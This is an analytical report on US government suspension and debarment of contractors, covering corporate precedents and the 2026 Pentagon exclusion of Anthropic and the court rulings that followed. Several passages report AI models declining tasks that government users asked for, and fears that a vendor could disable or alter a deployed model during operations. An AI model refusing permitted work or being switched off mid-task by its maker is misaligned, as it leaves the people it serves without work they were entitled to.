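The latest official figures, from the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress*, are for fiscal 2023, when agencies made 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments and 1,009 debarments. The committee published the report on December 31, 2024, and it was still the newest on the committee's *Reporting* page in July 2026.

These figures don't show how many companies lost their eligibility. If an agency suspends a company, proposes to debar it and then debars it, the committee counts three actions. It also counts individuals, many of whom already had criminal convictions. The Department of Homeland Security made 315 of the debarments. The General Services Administration, which arranges the cheap chatbot deals, made 16 and suspended nobody.

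The committee does not break its figures down by company size, but two former debarring officials have tried to. In *Suspension And Debarment*, Robbins and Nguyen (2025) looked up the companies that a group of major agencies had excluded. They generally counted a company as small if public sources showed fewer than 100 employees or yearly revenue below $10 million, a method they admit is "more art than science". Every year, the agencies excluded far more small US companies than large ones. Counting each party once, these agencies excluded 258 parties in fiscal 2025, down from 415 in fiscal 2024 and the lowest total in ten years of the study, according to Robbins's summary.

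The difference between small and large companies does not prove favoritism, because there are many more small contractors than large ones. Small companies may also be harder to rehabilitate. If the owner of a ten-person company forged the invoices, there may be nobody left to run it honestly, whereas a large company can dismiss a manager and hire a compliance officer.

A better test is how often the largest contractors lose their eligibility. Stevenson and Wagoner (2011), in *FCPA Sanctions*, cite a study by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, of the top 43 federal contractors. Many of these contractors had repeatedly broken the law or engaged in misconduct between 1990 and 2002, but the government excluded only one, for five days. Warnock (2021), in *Principled or Practical Responsibility*, similarly finds that large contractors' exclusions are short and often waived,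 while small contractors often lose years of business over comparatively minor offenses.

Robbins and Nguyen offer a more benign explanation for some of the recent decline. Agencies now often talk to a company before issuing a notice, and the company improves its controls to avoid exclusion. Staff cuts may also have contributed. But early talks probably favor companies that already employ lawyers and compliance staff, so even a fair process could widen the gap.

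### Boeing, IBM and BP

Four cases show what has happened when large suppliers got into serious trouble.

| Case | Conduct | Exclusion | Known waivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's launch units, 2003–2005 | Held a competitor's confidential documents during a bid | Three units, 20 months | At least two | Interim agreement with an outside compliance officer |
| IBM, 2008 | Allegedly obtained and used protected bidding information | Whole company, eight days | At least one | Interim agreement; IBM dropped a bid protest |
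| BP, 2012–2014 | Crimes connected with the Deepwater Horizon disaster | 25 entities, about 16 months | At least one | Five-year agreement with an independent auditor |
| Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes | Deceived the aviation regulator | None | None needed | Agreements with prosecutors |

In 1998, Boeing had thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's proprietary documents while the two companies were competing for Air Force rocket launches. The Air Force suspended three Boeing units on 24 July 2003. It also gave Lockheed Martin seven launches that Boeing had already won and disqualified Boeing from three more, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*.

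Within ten weeks of suspending Boeing, the Air Force ordered a launch from the company for a spy satellite agency. The Air Force said in *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (2003), posted by U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, that no other company could then fly the mission. According to POGO, the Air Force waived the suspension at least twice.

The suspension still hurt Boeing. It lasted 20 months, though officials had expected 60 to 90 days, and Boeing lost about $1.2 billion in revenue, according to Warwick in *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. Much of that loss presumably came from the lost launches rather than the suspension itself. Warwick counts eight reallocated launches, one more than the Air Force does.

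The Air Force made itself less dependent on Boeing by letting Lockheed Martin develop a launch site on the West Coast. But it didn't want to depend on Lockheed Martin alone. Peter Teets, the acting Air Force secretary, called it "imperative" to have two proven launch systems and planned to give Boeing money to help maintain its rocket facilities. In 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, so the Air Force kept two rockets but had one main supplier.

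IBM's exclusion was much shorter, at eight days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the company on 27 March 2008 over an $84 million contract. The agency's debarring official had found adequate evidence that IBM employees got protected information from an EPA employee and used it in negotiations, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears bid protests. Defense lawyers thought the official should have called IBM's lawyers first, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *IBM Suspended for Eight Days, All Hell Breaks Loose* (2008).

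Even those eight days disrupted GoArmyEd, a website IBM ran for soldiers to arrange their education. The Army was due to extend the contract on 1 April but couldn't while IBM was suspended, so the site went offline. Two days later the Army's own debarring official approved a waiver because IBM was the only contractor able to run the site, according to the U.S. Army Legal Services Agency's *Request for Compelling Reasons Determination* (2008). Suspending an AI vendor could cause the same problem when its one-year subscriptions came up for renewal.

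The EPA and IBM signed an agreement on the day of that waiver. IBM agreed to drop its protest over the contract, the Associated Press (2008) reported. It also agreed to pay for the investigation, cooperate with prosecutors and review its compliance program, according to Nextgov's *EPA lifts suspension of IBM* (2008). IBM put federal business at only about 1 percent of its revenue, according to the E-Commerce Times, yet it settled within days. A company may therefore care more about its eligibility for government contracts than their share of its revenue suggests.

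The BP case is the closest precedent involving a safety disaster. BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. The EPA suspended the company only on 28 November 2012, after BP had agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes. BP had been the Pentagon's largest oil supplier in 2011, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA Bars BP from Bidding on Government Contracts*, and it kept its existing contracts.

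The Pentagon could replace most of BP's fuel. A spokeswoman for its purchasing agency told Smith, a reporter at the Center for Public Integrity, that the agency expected offers from other suppliers. The Pentagon had less choice at one Romanian airport used by US aircraft, where only a BP affiliate supplied fuel directly to planes. In its *Request for Determination that Compelling Reasons Exist*, the Defense Logistics Agency asked for permission to buy there during the suspension, and its superiors approved.

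The EPA lifted BP's suspension in March 2014, shortly before the government offered more than 40 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico for oil and gas leasing. According to PBS, BP had to follow ethics and safety requirements for five years and withdraw its lawsuit over the suspension. The agreement covered 25 suspended entities (Oil & Gas Journal, *EPA lifts post-Macondo contract suspension in agreement with BP*, 2014). It also settled matters arising from two older convictions, in 2007 and 2009 (EPA, text of the agreement, 2014).

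Those convictions matter because the EPA had already had a chance to act. POGO's *EPA Sends Message with BP Suspension* alleges that the agency moved to exclude BP in 2009 but backed off under pressure from the Pentagon. The blowout came a year later. Losing some fuel contracts might not have made BP's drilling safer, but if the allegation is right, the Pentagon's need for fuel protected a supplier with a bad safety record.

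No agency publicly suspended or debarred Boeing over the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the company admitted that employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the plane's flight-control software, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors later said that Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea, then dismissed the case in November 2025 after prosecutors reached a new settlement with the company. The Air Force chose Boeing to build the F-47 fighter in March 2025, while the case was still open.

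Boeing had misled a government safety agency about software, with deadly results, which is about as strong a case for examining present responsibility as anyone could expect. One could still defend the government's restraint because the deception concerned a commercial airliner, and Boeing changed its leadership and paid heavily. An AI developer whose public model caused a disaster might escape exclusion for similar reasons, especially if its government version worked well.

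### The argument over "too big to debar"

Stevenson and Wagoner argue that big companies get away with corruption because agencies won't use debarment, their strongest sanction. Their main example is BAE Systems, a British arms maker. In March 2010 it paid about $400 million to settle a US criminal case over corrupt payments abroad, and within a year federal agencies had awarded it more than $6 billion in contracts. They think companies can treat fines that size as a cost of doing business, but would find it much harder to recover from losing all new contracts for even two years.

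They would also expect the threat to make more companies report their own bribery in the hope of leniency. The Justice Department told Congress that *mandatory* debarment would do the opposite, because companies facing automatic exclusion would have less reason to confess or to fix their controls. Both claims can be true if officials keep discretion and use it to reward disclosure. An AI vendor deciding whether to report a dangerous incident would have the same incentives.

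Stevenson and Wagoner partly blame prosecutors for BAE avoiding debarment, because they charged the company with making false statements instead of violating the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. That seems to misread the US rules, which list a conviction for false statements as a cause for debarment. The choice of charge mattered more in Europe, where a corruption conviction could have triggered mandatory exclusion. The Justice Department also said the criminal conduct had not involved BAE's American subsidiary, which would have helped the company argue that US agencies were not at risk.

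Tillipman's reply, *A House of Cards Falls* (2012), disputes the premise that debarment should punish. Because the FAR bans punitive debarment, an official may not exclude BAE to deter other companies. Tillipman adds that large contractors perform critical government functions and employ thousands of people who did nothing wrong. Almost any large company will sometimes have a dishonest employee, and a government that excluded all such companies would have few suppliers left.

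Tillipman has the stronger legal argument. If a company has removed the wrongdoers and fixed its controls, the size of its next contract is not a reason to debar it. Administrative agreements are meant to secure such reforms, but by the committee's count, agencies signed only 47 in fiscal 2023, including 24 at the Pentagon. The total was more than 70 percent lower than two years earlier. If exclusions and agreements are both falling, agreements can't be replacing exclusions one for one, though informal talks might be.

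The legal reply doesn't answer Stevenson and Wagoner's practical complaint, because dependence can still tempt an official to accept weak evidence of reform, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from a sound judgment. In the longer term, they propose that the government spread its business among more suppliers so that it can do without one of them. Tillipman could accept that remedy without treating debarment as a punishment.

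Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the "Too Big to Debar" Problem a Problem?* (2015) asks why a government would want debarment in addition to fines. If the aim were only to increase the penalty, Congress could raise the fines, and agencies would not have to give up a supplier. The post also discusses partial debarment, which would exclude only some of a company's business. The Air Force did something similar when it suspended three of Boeing's units. Partial debarment is harder with an AI developer, because the same model may power its chatbot, its coding agent and another company's intelligence software.

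### When the threat of debarment deters

Economists have mostly studied debarment for bribery and bid-rigging, but the basic calculation also works for a developer tempted to skip a safety test. Let *b* be what the company gains from misconduct, *p* the chance that officials catch it, *F* the fine, *V* the profit it would lose through exclusion, and *q* the chance that officials actually exclude it once caught. A company that cares only about expected profit will behave when

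*b* < *p*(*F* + *qV*).

In *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (2017), Emmanuelle Auriol and Tina Søreide modeled corrupt suppliers who compete for government contracts over time. They found that debarment makes little difference in highly competitive markets, because future contracts there bring little profit. It can deter corruption in markets with few competitors, provided that companies value future contracts and face some risk of detection. But removing a supplier also weakens competition and can make it easier for the remaining suppliers to collude.

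Frontier AI has few sellers, which makes future contracts more valuable and the threat of debarment stronger, but also makes officials more reluctant to exclude anyone. Suppose officials catch 30 percent of serious safety violations and exclude the vendor in half of those cases. If exclusion costs the vendor $100 million in profit, the expected cost of a violation is $15 million, before any fine. If exclusion costs $2 billion, the expected cost rises to $300 million. A developer might still accept that if it expected to earn more by releasing a model a month before its competitors.

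Officials don't have to catch a vendor that openly refuses a use, so *p* equals 1. The power to exclude vendors therefore puts more pressure on one that announces its limits than on one that quietly skips a test, which should worry people who want to use that power for safety.

In *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (2021), Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pedro Robalo ran laboratory auctions in which participants played companies bidding for contracts and could collude to keep prices high. The researchers varied whether colluders faced exclusion and for how long. Debarment reduced collusion and lowered bids, and longer exclusions deterred collusion more. But while colluders were excluded, the remaining participants bid higher, and the cheapest supplier won the contract less often. The participants were students with no shareholders or reputation to protect, so the direction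 of these results is more useful than their size.

Christiane Szerman's *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment* (2023) used Brazilian administrative records to track companies and their workers before and after debarment. Employment at the companies fell considerably and workers' yearly earnings dropped, mainly because the companies lost government contracts. This supports Tillipman's concern about innocent employees. It also confirms that exclusion can hurt a company badly enough to deter, although the study doesn't show whether other companies behaved better as a result.

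None of this research concerns product safety. Bribery and collusion are plainly wrong and usually deliberate, whereas AI developers may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. A harsher threat can't make a developer comply with a standard it doesn't understand. The finding about the remaining bidders probably does apply to AI. If the government excludes one of three leading AI vendors, the other two may be able to charge more when the $1 introductory offers end.

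### How replaceable a frontier AI vendor is

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest models available to the public. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). xAI and Meta also offer somewhat weaker models. An agency could also run an open-weight model, which no vendor could withdraw once the agency had downloaded the files. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones.

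Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore closer substitutes for one another than Boeing and Lockheed Martin were in September 2003, when only Boeing could launch a particular satellite. An agency that loses the best model can probably buy one nearly as good, at least on general benchmarks. The ranking also changes so often that a vendor could be indispensable when a three-year debarment begins and replaceable when it ends, or the reverse.

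Hegseth took a similar view when he met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, according to an account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. At the same meeting he warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. That threat is odd if the Pentagon could easily replace Claude. He may have meant that it could do so eventually but would prefer not to.

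How long it takes to replace a model depends on what it is used for. The federal personnel office blocked access to Claude on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. One company that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Staff who use a chatbot to summarize documents can presumably switch to another with little disruption.

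Deeply embedded models take longer to replace. Trump gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove them from all systems and networks. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before operational use by comparing its answers with earlier results and with what people would say. A replacement from another vendor would presumably need similar testing. Software built around one model may also behave differently with another, even if both score equally well on benchmarks.

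An agency can credibly threaten to drop one frontier AI vendor if it allows itself several months, but not to drop all of them at once. If it demanded a safety test that every leading developer failed, it would have to delay the requirement, grant waivers or do without the best models. The same limit applies to a contract term allowing any lawful use. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because OpenAI was willing to sign within hours. If Google and xAI had also insisted on restrictions, Hegseth would have found it much harder to refuse them.

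### What each side stands to lose

Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year at most. In its lawsuit, the company told the court that the full restrictions, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be at least 20 times the yearly value of the agreement.

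Most of that threat came through other companies. Hegseth had announced that no contractor, supplier or partner doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. A defense company that used Claude to write code for civilian airliners would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and few would have chosen Anthropic. Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon.

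Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, and the full restrictions were not in force for long. Judge Lin blocked them in March, although a different court later upheld a separate exclusion under section 4713. But contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude before she ruled, and more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. Some customers may leave because they fear what the government will do next, even if it cannot force them to.

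An ordinary debarment would probably have hurt Anthropic much less than Hegseth's announcement, which went well beyond what debarment allows, because contractors could still have bought Claude for their private business. Advocates who want debarment to frighten reckless AI developers should not assume that it would have the same force.

The government's losses are harder to measure in dollars. It loses access to one of the best models and to the staff who know how to adapt it, and spends months moving software to another vendor. It also loses bargaining power with the vendors that remain. If an adversary's best coding or cyber tools improved every few months, a six-month gap could matter more than the price of any contract.

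The government's later interest in another Anthropic model suggests that these losses were real. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after the exclusion, Anthropic announced a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Anthropic described the talks as productive in its evidence.

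The court cited news reports from that month that OMB was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In late August the court found that the government was still discussing collaboration on Mythos in sensitive areas.

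These agencies may not have been defying their superiors, since the March injunction had restored the earlier position. An agency might also reasonably use a model to find software flaws while distrusting it in a weapons system. But it is hard to see why the National Security Agency would want software from a company it thought likely to sabotage its own products. The simpler explanation is that Mythos could do something useful that the government couldn't easily get elsewhere, so "many other vendors" was too optimistic, at least for that task.

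### Stronger levers than debarment

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such measures, together with a nominally voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to models before release, amount to a licensing system in practice.

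Debarment would have left those models on sale to everyone except the government. Export controls took the models off the market, so the controls could prevent harm to the public as well as to agencies. They also put pressure on the developer's whole business, not just its government sales. In the earlier formula, *V* becomes the profit from the company's best products while the order lasts. A three-week withdrawal could cost a developer more than losing a modest federal contract for years.

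Commerce also did not have to show that Anthropic lacked present responsibility. That helps someone worried about a dangerous model, because Commerce can consider what the model might do in the wrong hands rather than whether the company keeps its promises. But the same breadth makes export controls a powerful weapon against a vendor that refuses to allow a particular use, if officials are willing to find a security reason. Export controls also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong, and a government under pressure from those customers may lift the controls before anyone has fixed the problem.

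The Defense Production Act would make a vendor supply its product instead of shutting it out. It would suit a government that can't do without a model, but would be of little use against an unsafe release. A court might have to decide whether the law can make a company provide a model without its usual limits, which is a different demand from requiring it to fill military orders for steel before civilian ones.

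Agencies also have milder options that let them keep a supplier. The Air Force did much of the damage to Boeing by giving its launches to Lockheed Martin. An agency that bought from two AI vendors could move work from the one that missed its testing deadlines to the one that met them, and move it back once the first caught up. Officials might be more willing to do this because the vendor would lose money but the agency would keep access to its models. But before any dispute began, the agency would need software that works with both vendors' models and contracts that let it shift orders.

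## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under sections 3252 and 4713 at the same time, and Trump told every agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon neither suspended the company nor proposed to debar it. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. On 27 August 2026, Judge Lin ruled in San Francisco that nearly all of the government's other actions were unlawful. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one.

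The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, so both courts could in principle be right. But they also drew opposite conclusions from some of the same facts, and the wording of the statutes doesn't explain that.

### How the negotiations failed

Anthropic already had a separate usage policy for military customers when it made its agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. By January 2026 this policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic kept both restrictions when the Pentagon asked for a term allowing any lawful use in fall 2025.

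Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei did not think Claude could yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and he worried that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if Anthropic was the wrong choice.

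The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two sides were arguing more about who would decide on a future operation than about any planned one.

The argument became more urgent when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic put media reports into the court record that describe the company raising concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Six days after the raid, Hegseth issued the memorandum that made any-lawful-use terms mandatory in Pentagon AI contracts.

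Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he would use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe or insecure.

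Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The posts and the paperwork

Trump announced his ban on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to do any business with the company, and said the decision was final.

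Civilian agencies started to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By the following week, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency had issued stop-work orders.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March but, according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until 19 March.

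On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still negotiating. He had seen Amodei's latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and told offices to write the ban into current and future contracts. (Bot Mutiny, following the D.C. Circuit, dates this order to 6 March.)

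Debarment would have given Anthropic more protection in some respects, since under either supply-chain statute the Pentagon could exclude the company indefinitely without finding wrongdoing. But debarment would also have reached further than the Pentagon's two designations, which covered only Pentagon purchases. Only Trump's post extended the ban to civilian agencies.

### The Pentagon's reasons

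Michael's memorandum contains nearly all of the government's original reasoning. Parts of it are more persuasive than the language of the two posts suggests.

His first worry was depending on a company that keeps reshaping its product. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, so that the model weighs helpfulness against possible harm and respects values such as privacy. Anthropic also blocks specific tasks, such as making biological weapons. The judges noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One instance was presumably the disease-control episode, which involved the ordinary commercial model. A military buyer can reasonably worry that a company with strong views about warfare will train those views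 into the next version of its model.

Michael also cited the operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in it, and Michael wrote that this created doubts about whether the company would disable its software. A commander could find the question alarming even if the executive meant nothing by it, but the evidence that Anthropic might have interfered is thin. The company suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to the use. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it, and his memorandum described the use as clearly permitted under the existing terms.

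Michael's remaining argument was about trust. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and had used the negotiations for publicity, becoming more hostile in the press as the talks continued. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to a 4 December meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have thought this was flexible, but an officer in the middle of a battle would be unlikely to want to wait for a company's permission.

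The government's case looks strongest when it combines concerns about the model's unpredictability with concerns about its maker's objections. Any large AI model is somewhat unpredictable, and any supplier may disagree with its customer. But a customer has more reason to worry when a model is hard to inspect and its maker openly objects to some of the customer's plans than when only one of these is true. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

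### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Both statutes require the official to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ mainly in how they define risk.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
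| What they might do it to | A national security system, from design to maintenance | Covered information technology, from design to retirement |
| Possible result | Someone spies on, blocks, disrupts or degrades the system | Someone spies on, blocks, disrupts or manipulates the product or the information on it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |

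Congress passed what became section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a globalized technology industry would expose the Pentagon to attacks on its networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms gave the company an "operational veto" and that this was enough to meet the definition.

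Judge Lin disagreed. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a vendor doesn't become a potential adversary of the United States by asking hard questions or insisting on its terms. If it did, officials could use section 3252 against any supplier they found difficult, and contractors' ordinary protections would mean little.

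Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, applied a broader definition. Section 4713 does not mention an adversary, and "any person" plainly includes an American company. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how the product works by training Claude to decline certain tasks, and may deny the Pentagon a function it wants. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought them irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

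The majority's reading seems to apply well beyond this dispute. Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. OpenAI accepted an any-lawful-use term but kept control of its technical safety systems, which a future defense secretary could presumably call a supply-chain risk too. An official would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary and that milder measures would not work, so the government's power to exclude vendors depends heavily on how strict those two requirements are.

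CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects to the ruling on similar grounds and warns that it leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is one of the four technology trade associations that supported Anthropic in the case, so its criticism is unsurprising. But contractors would have good reason to be uncertain even if the ruling is correct.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

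Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded from these other terms that Congress meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

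She also considered that any vendor replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Negotiation would change considerably if one party could declare the other a threat to national security for refusing a clause. Henderson had already openly criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

The majority based its answer on the text. Congress could have limited the definition to adversaries or malicious conduct, and it had used narrower language in section 3252, but in section 4713 it put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. "Extract data" does not obviously imply malice, because a company might openly collect its customers' data for commercial reasons.

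Still, Henderson arguably explains better why the verbs appear together. "Otherwise manipulate" suggests that the items before it are examples of manipulation, and the first two involve deliberate harm. If "manipulate" simply meant "handle" or "control", as it sometimes does, it would cover every software update, and Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage. The majority could reply that the requirement of a national security need filters out the harmless cases.

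In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) uses the law's history to make a related criticism. He argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words show that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

### Where the courts disagreed

The table compares the two rulings on the main issues. Judge Lin reviewed the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713.

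| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The statute is about covert acts by an adversary | Good motives make no difference |
| Technical risk | Anthropic can't alter deployed models, and its future models pose no special risk | Anthropic shapes every new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that Hegseth considered any | Hegseth could choose a clean break |
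| Notice | Due before the exclusion, because there was no emergency | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Cause of the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

#### Technical risk

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In a declaration of 17 March, he still called this "reasonably likely". A week later, he dropped the claim in a second declaration and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

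The Pentagon did not answer Anthropic's evidence on this point. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a Claude model, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon then tests and can refuse to install. The Pentagon had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

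The remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. Judge Lin answered that many technology vendors could try the same thing. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart.

The D.C. Circuit was less reassured by the fact that installed models don't change. Anthropic told the judges that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and the majority replied that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because a military that never updated Claude would soon have an outdated tool. Testing each new version will catch many problems, but it can't cover every prompt that might matter in a war.

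An unwelcome update is much less dangerous than a shutdown during a battle, because the Pentagon could keep using the old version of Claude while it found another supplier. The two restrictions in dispute were only contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce technically. They would threaten operations only if Anthropic trained the same limits into a later model and the Pentagon either missed them in testing or needed the model anyway.

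#### Less intrusive measures

Hegseth sent Congress six identical letters about the section 3252 designation, stating that less intrusive measures were not available. The statute also required him to tell the committees which measures he had considered and why they would not work. The letters did not do so, and Judge Lin found no such discussion elsewhere in the record.

Judge Lin said the Pentagon could instead have stopped buying Claude and used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove it, with help that Anthropic had already offered. The government argued that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memorandum, and that debarment already restricts subcontracts with an excluded company.

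The majority in Washington was more willing to accept a complete break. It thought Hegseth could avoid the delay, cost and uncertainty of examining each use of Claude by each prime contractor. That is a sensible reason, particularly if contractors often can't tell where they have used the model. But almost any agency could give it, since banning a product is nearly always simpler than working out which uses are safe. If convenience is enough, the requirement to consider milder measures will seldom protect a vendor.

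#### Notice

Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for being called a security risk only after it had sued. Judge Lin thought this mattered because the main fear in Michael's memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up. She found no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

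The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon could give notice after acting because it needed to move quickly. It added that any breach of the statute's notice rule was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost.

This reasoning is stronger if the later review was genuine. Hegseth had announced in February that the decision was final and had defended it in two courts before he considered Anthropic's response. He might have rejected the same arguments in February, but officials are generally easier to persuade before they commit themselves in public.

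#### Speech or the refused term

Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the speech caused the harm.

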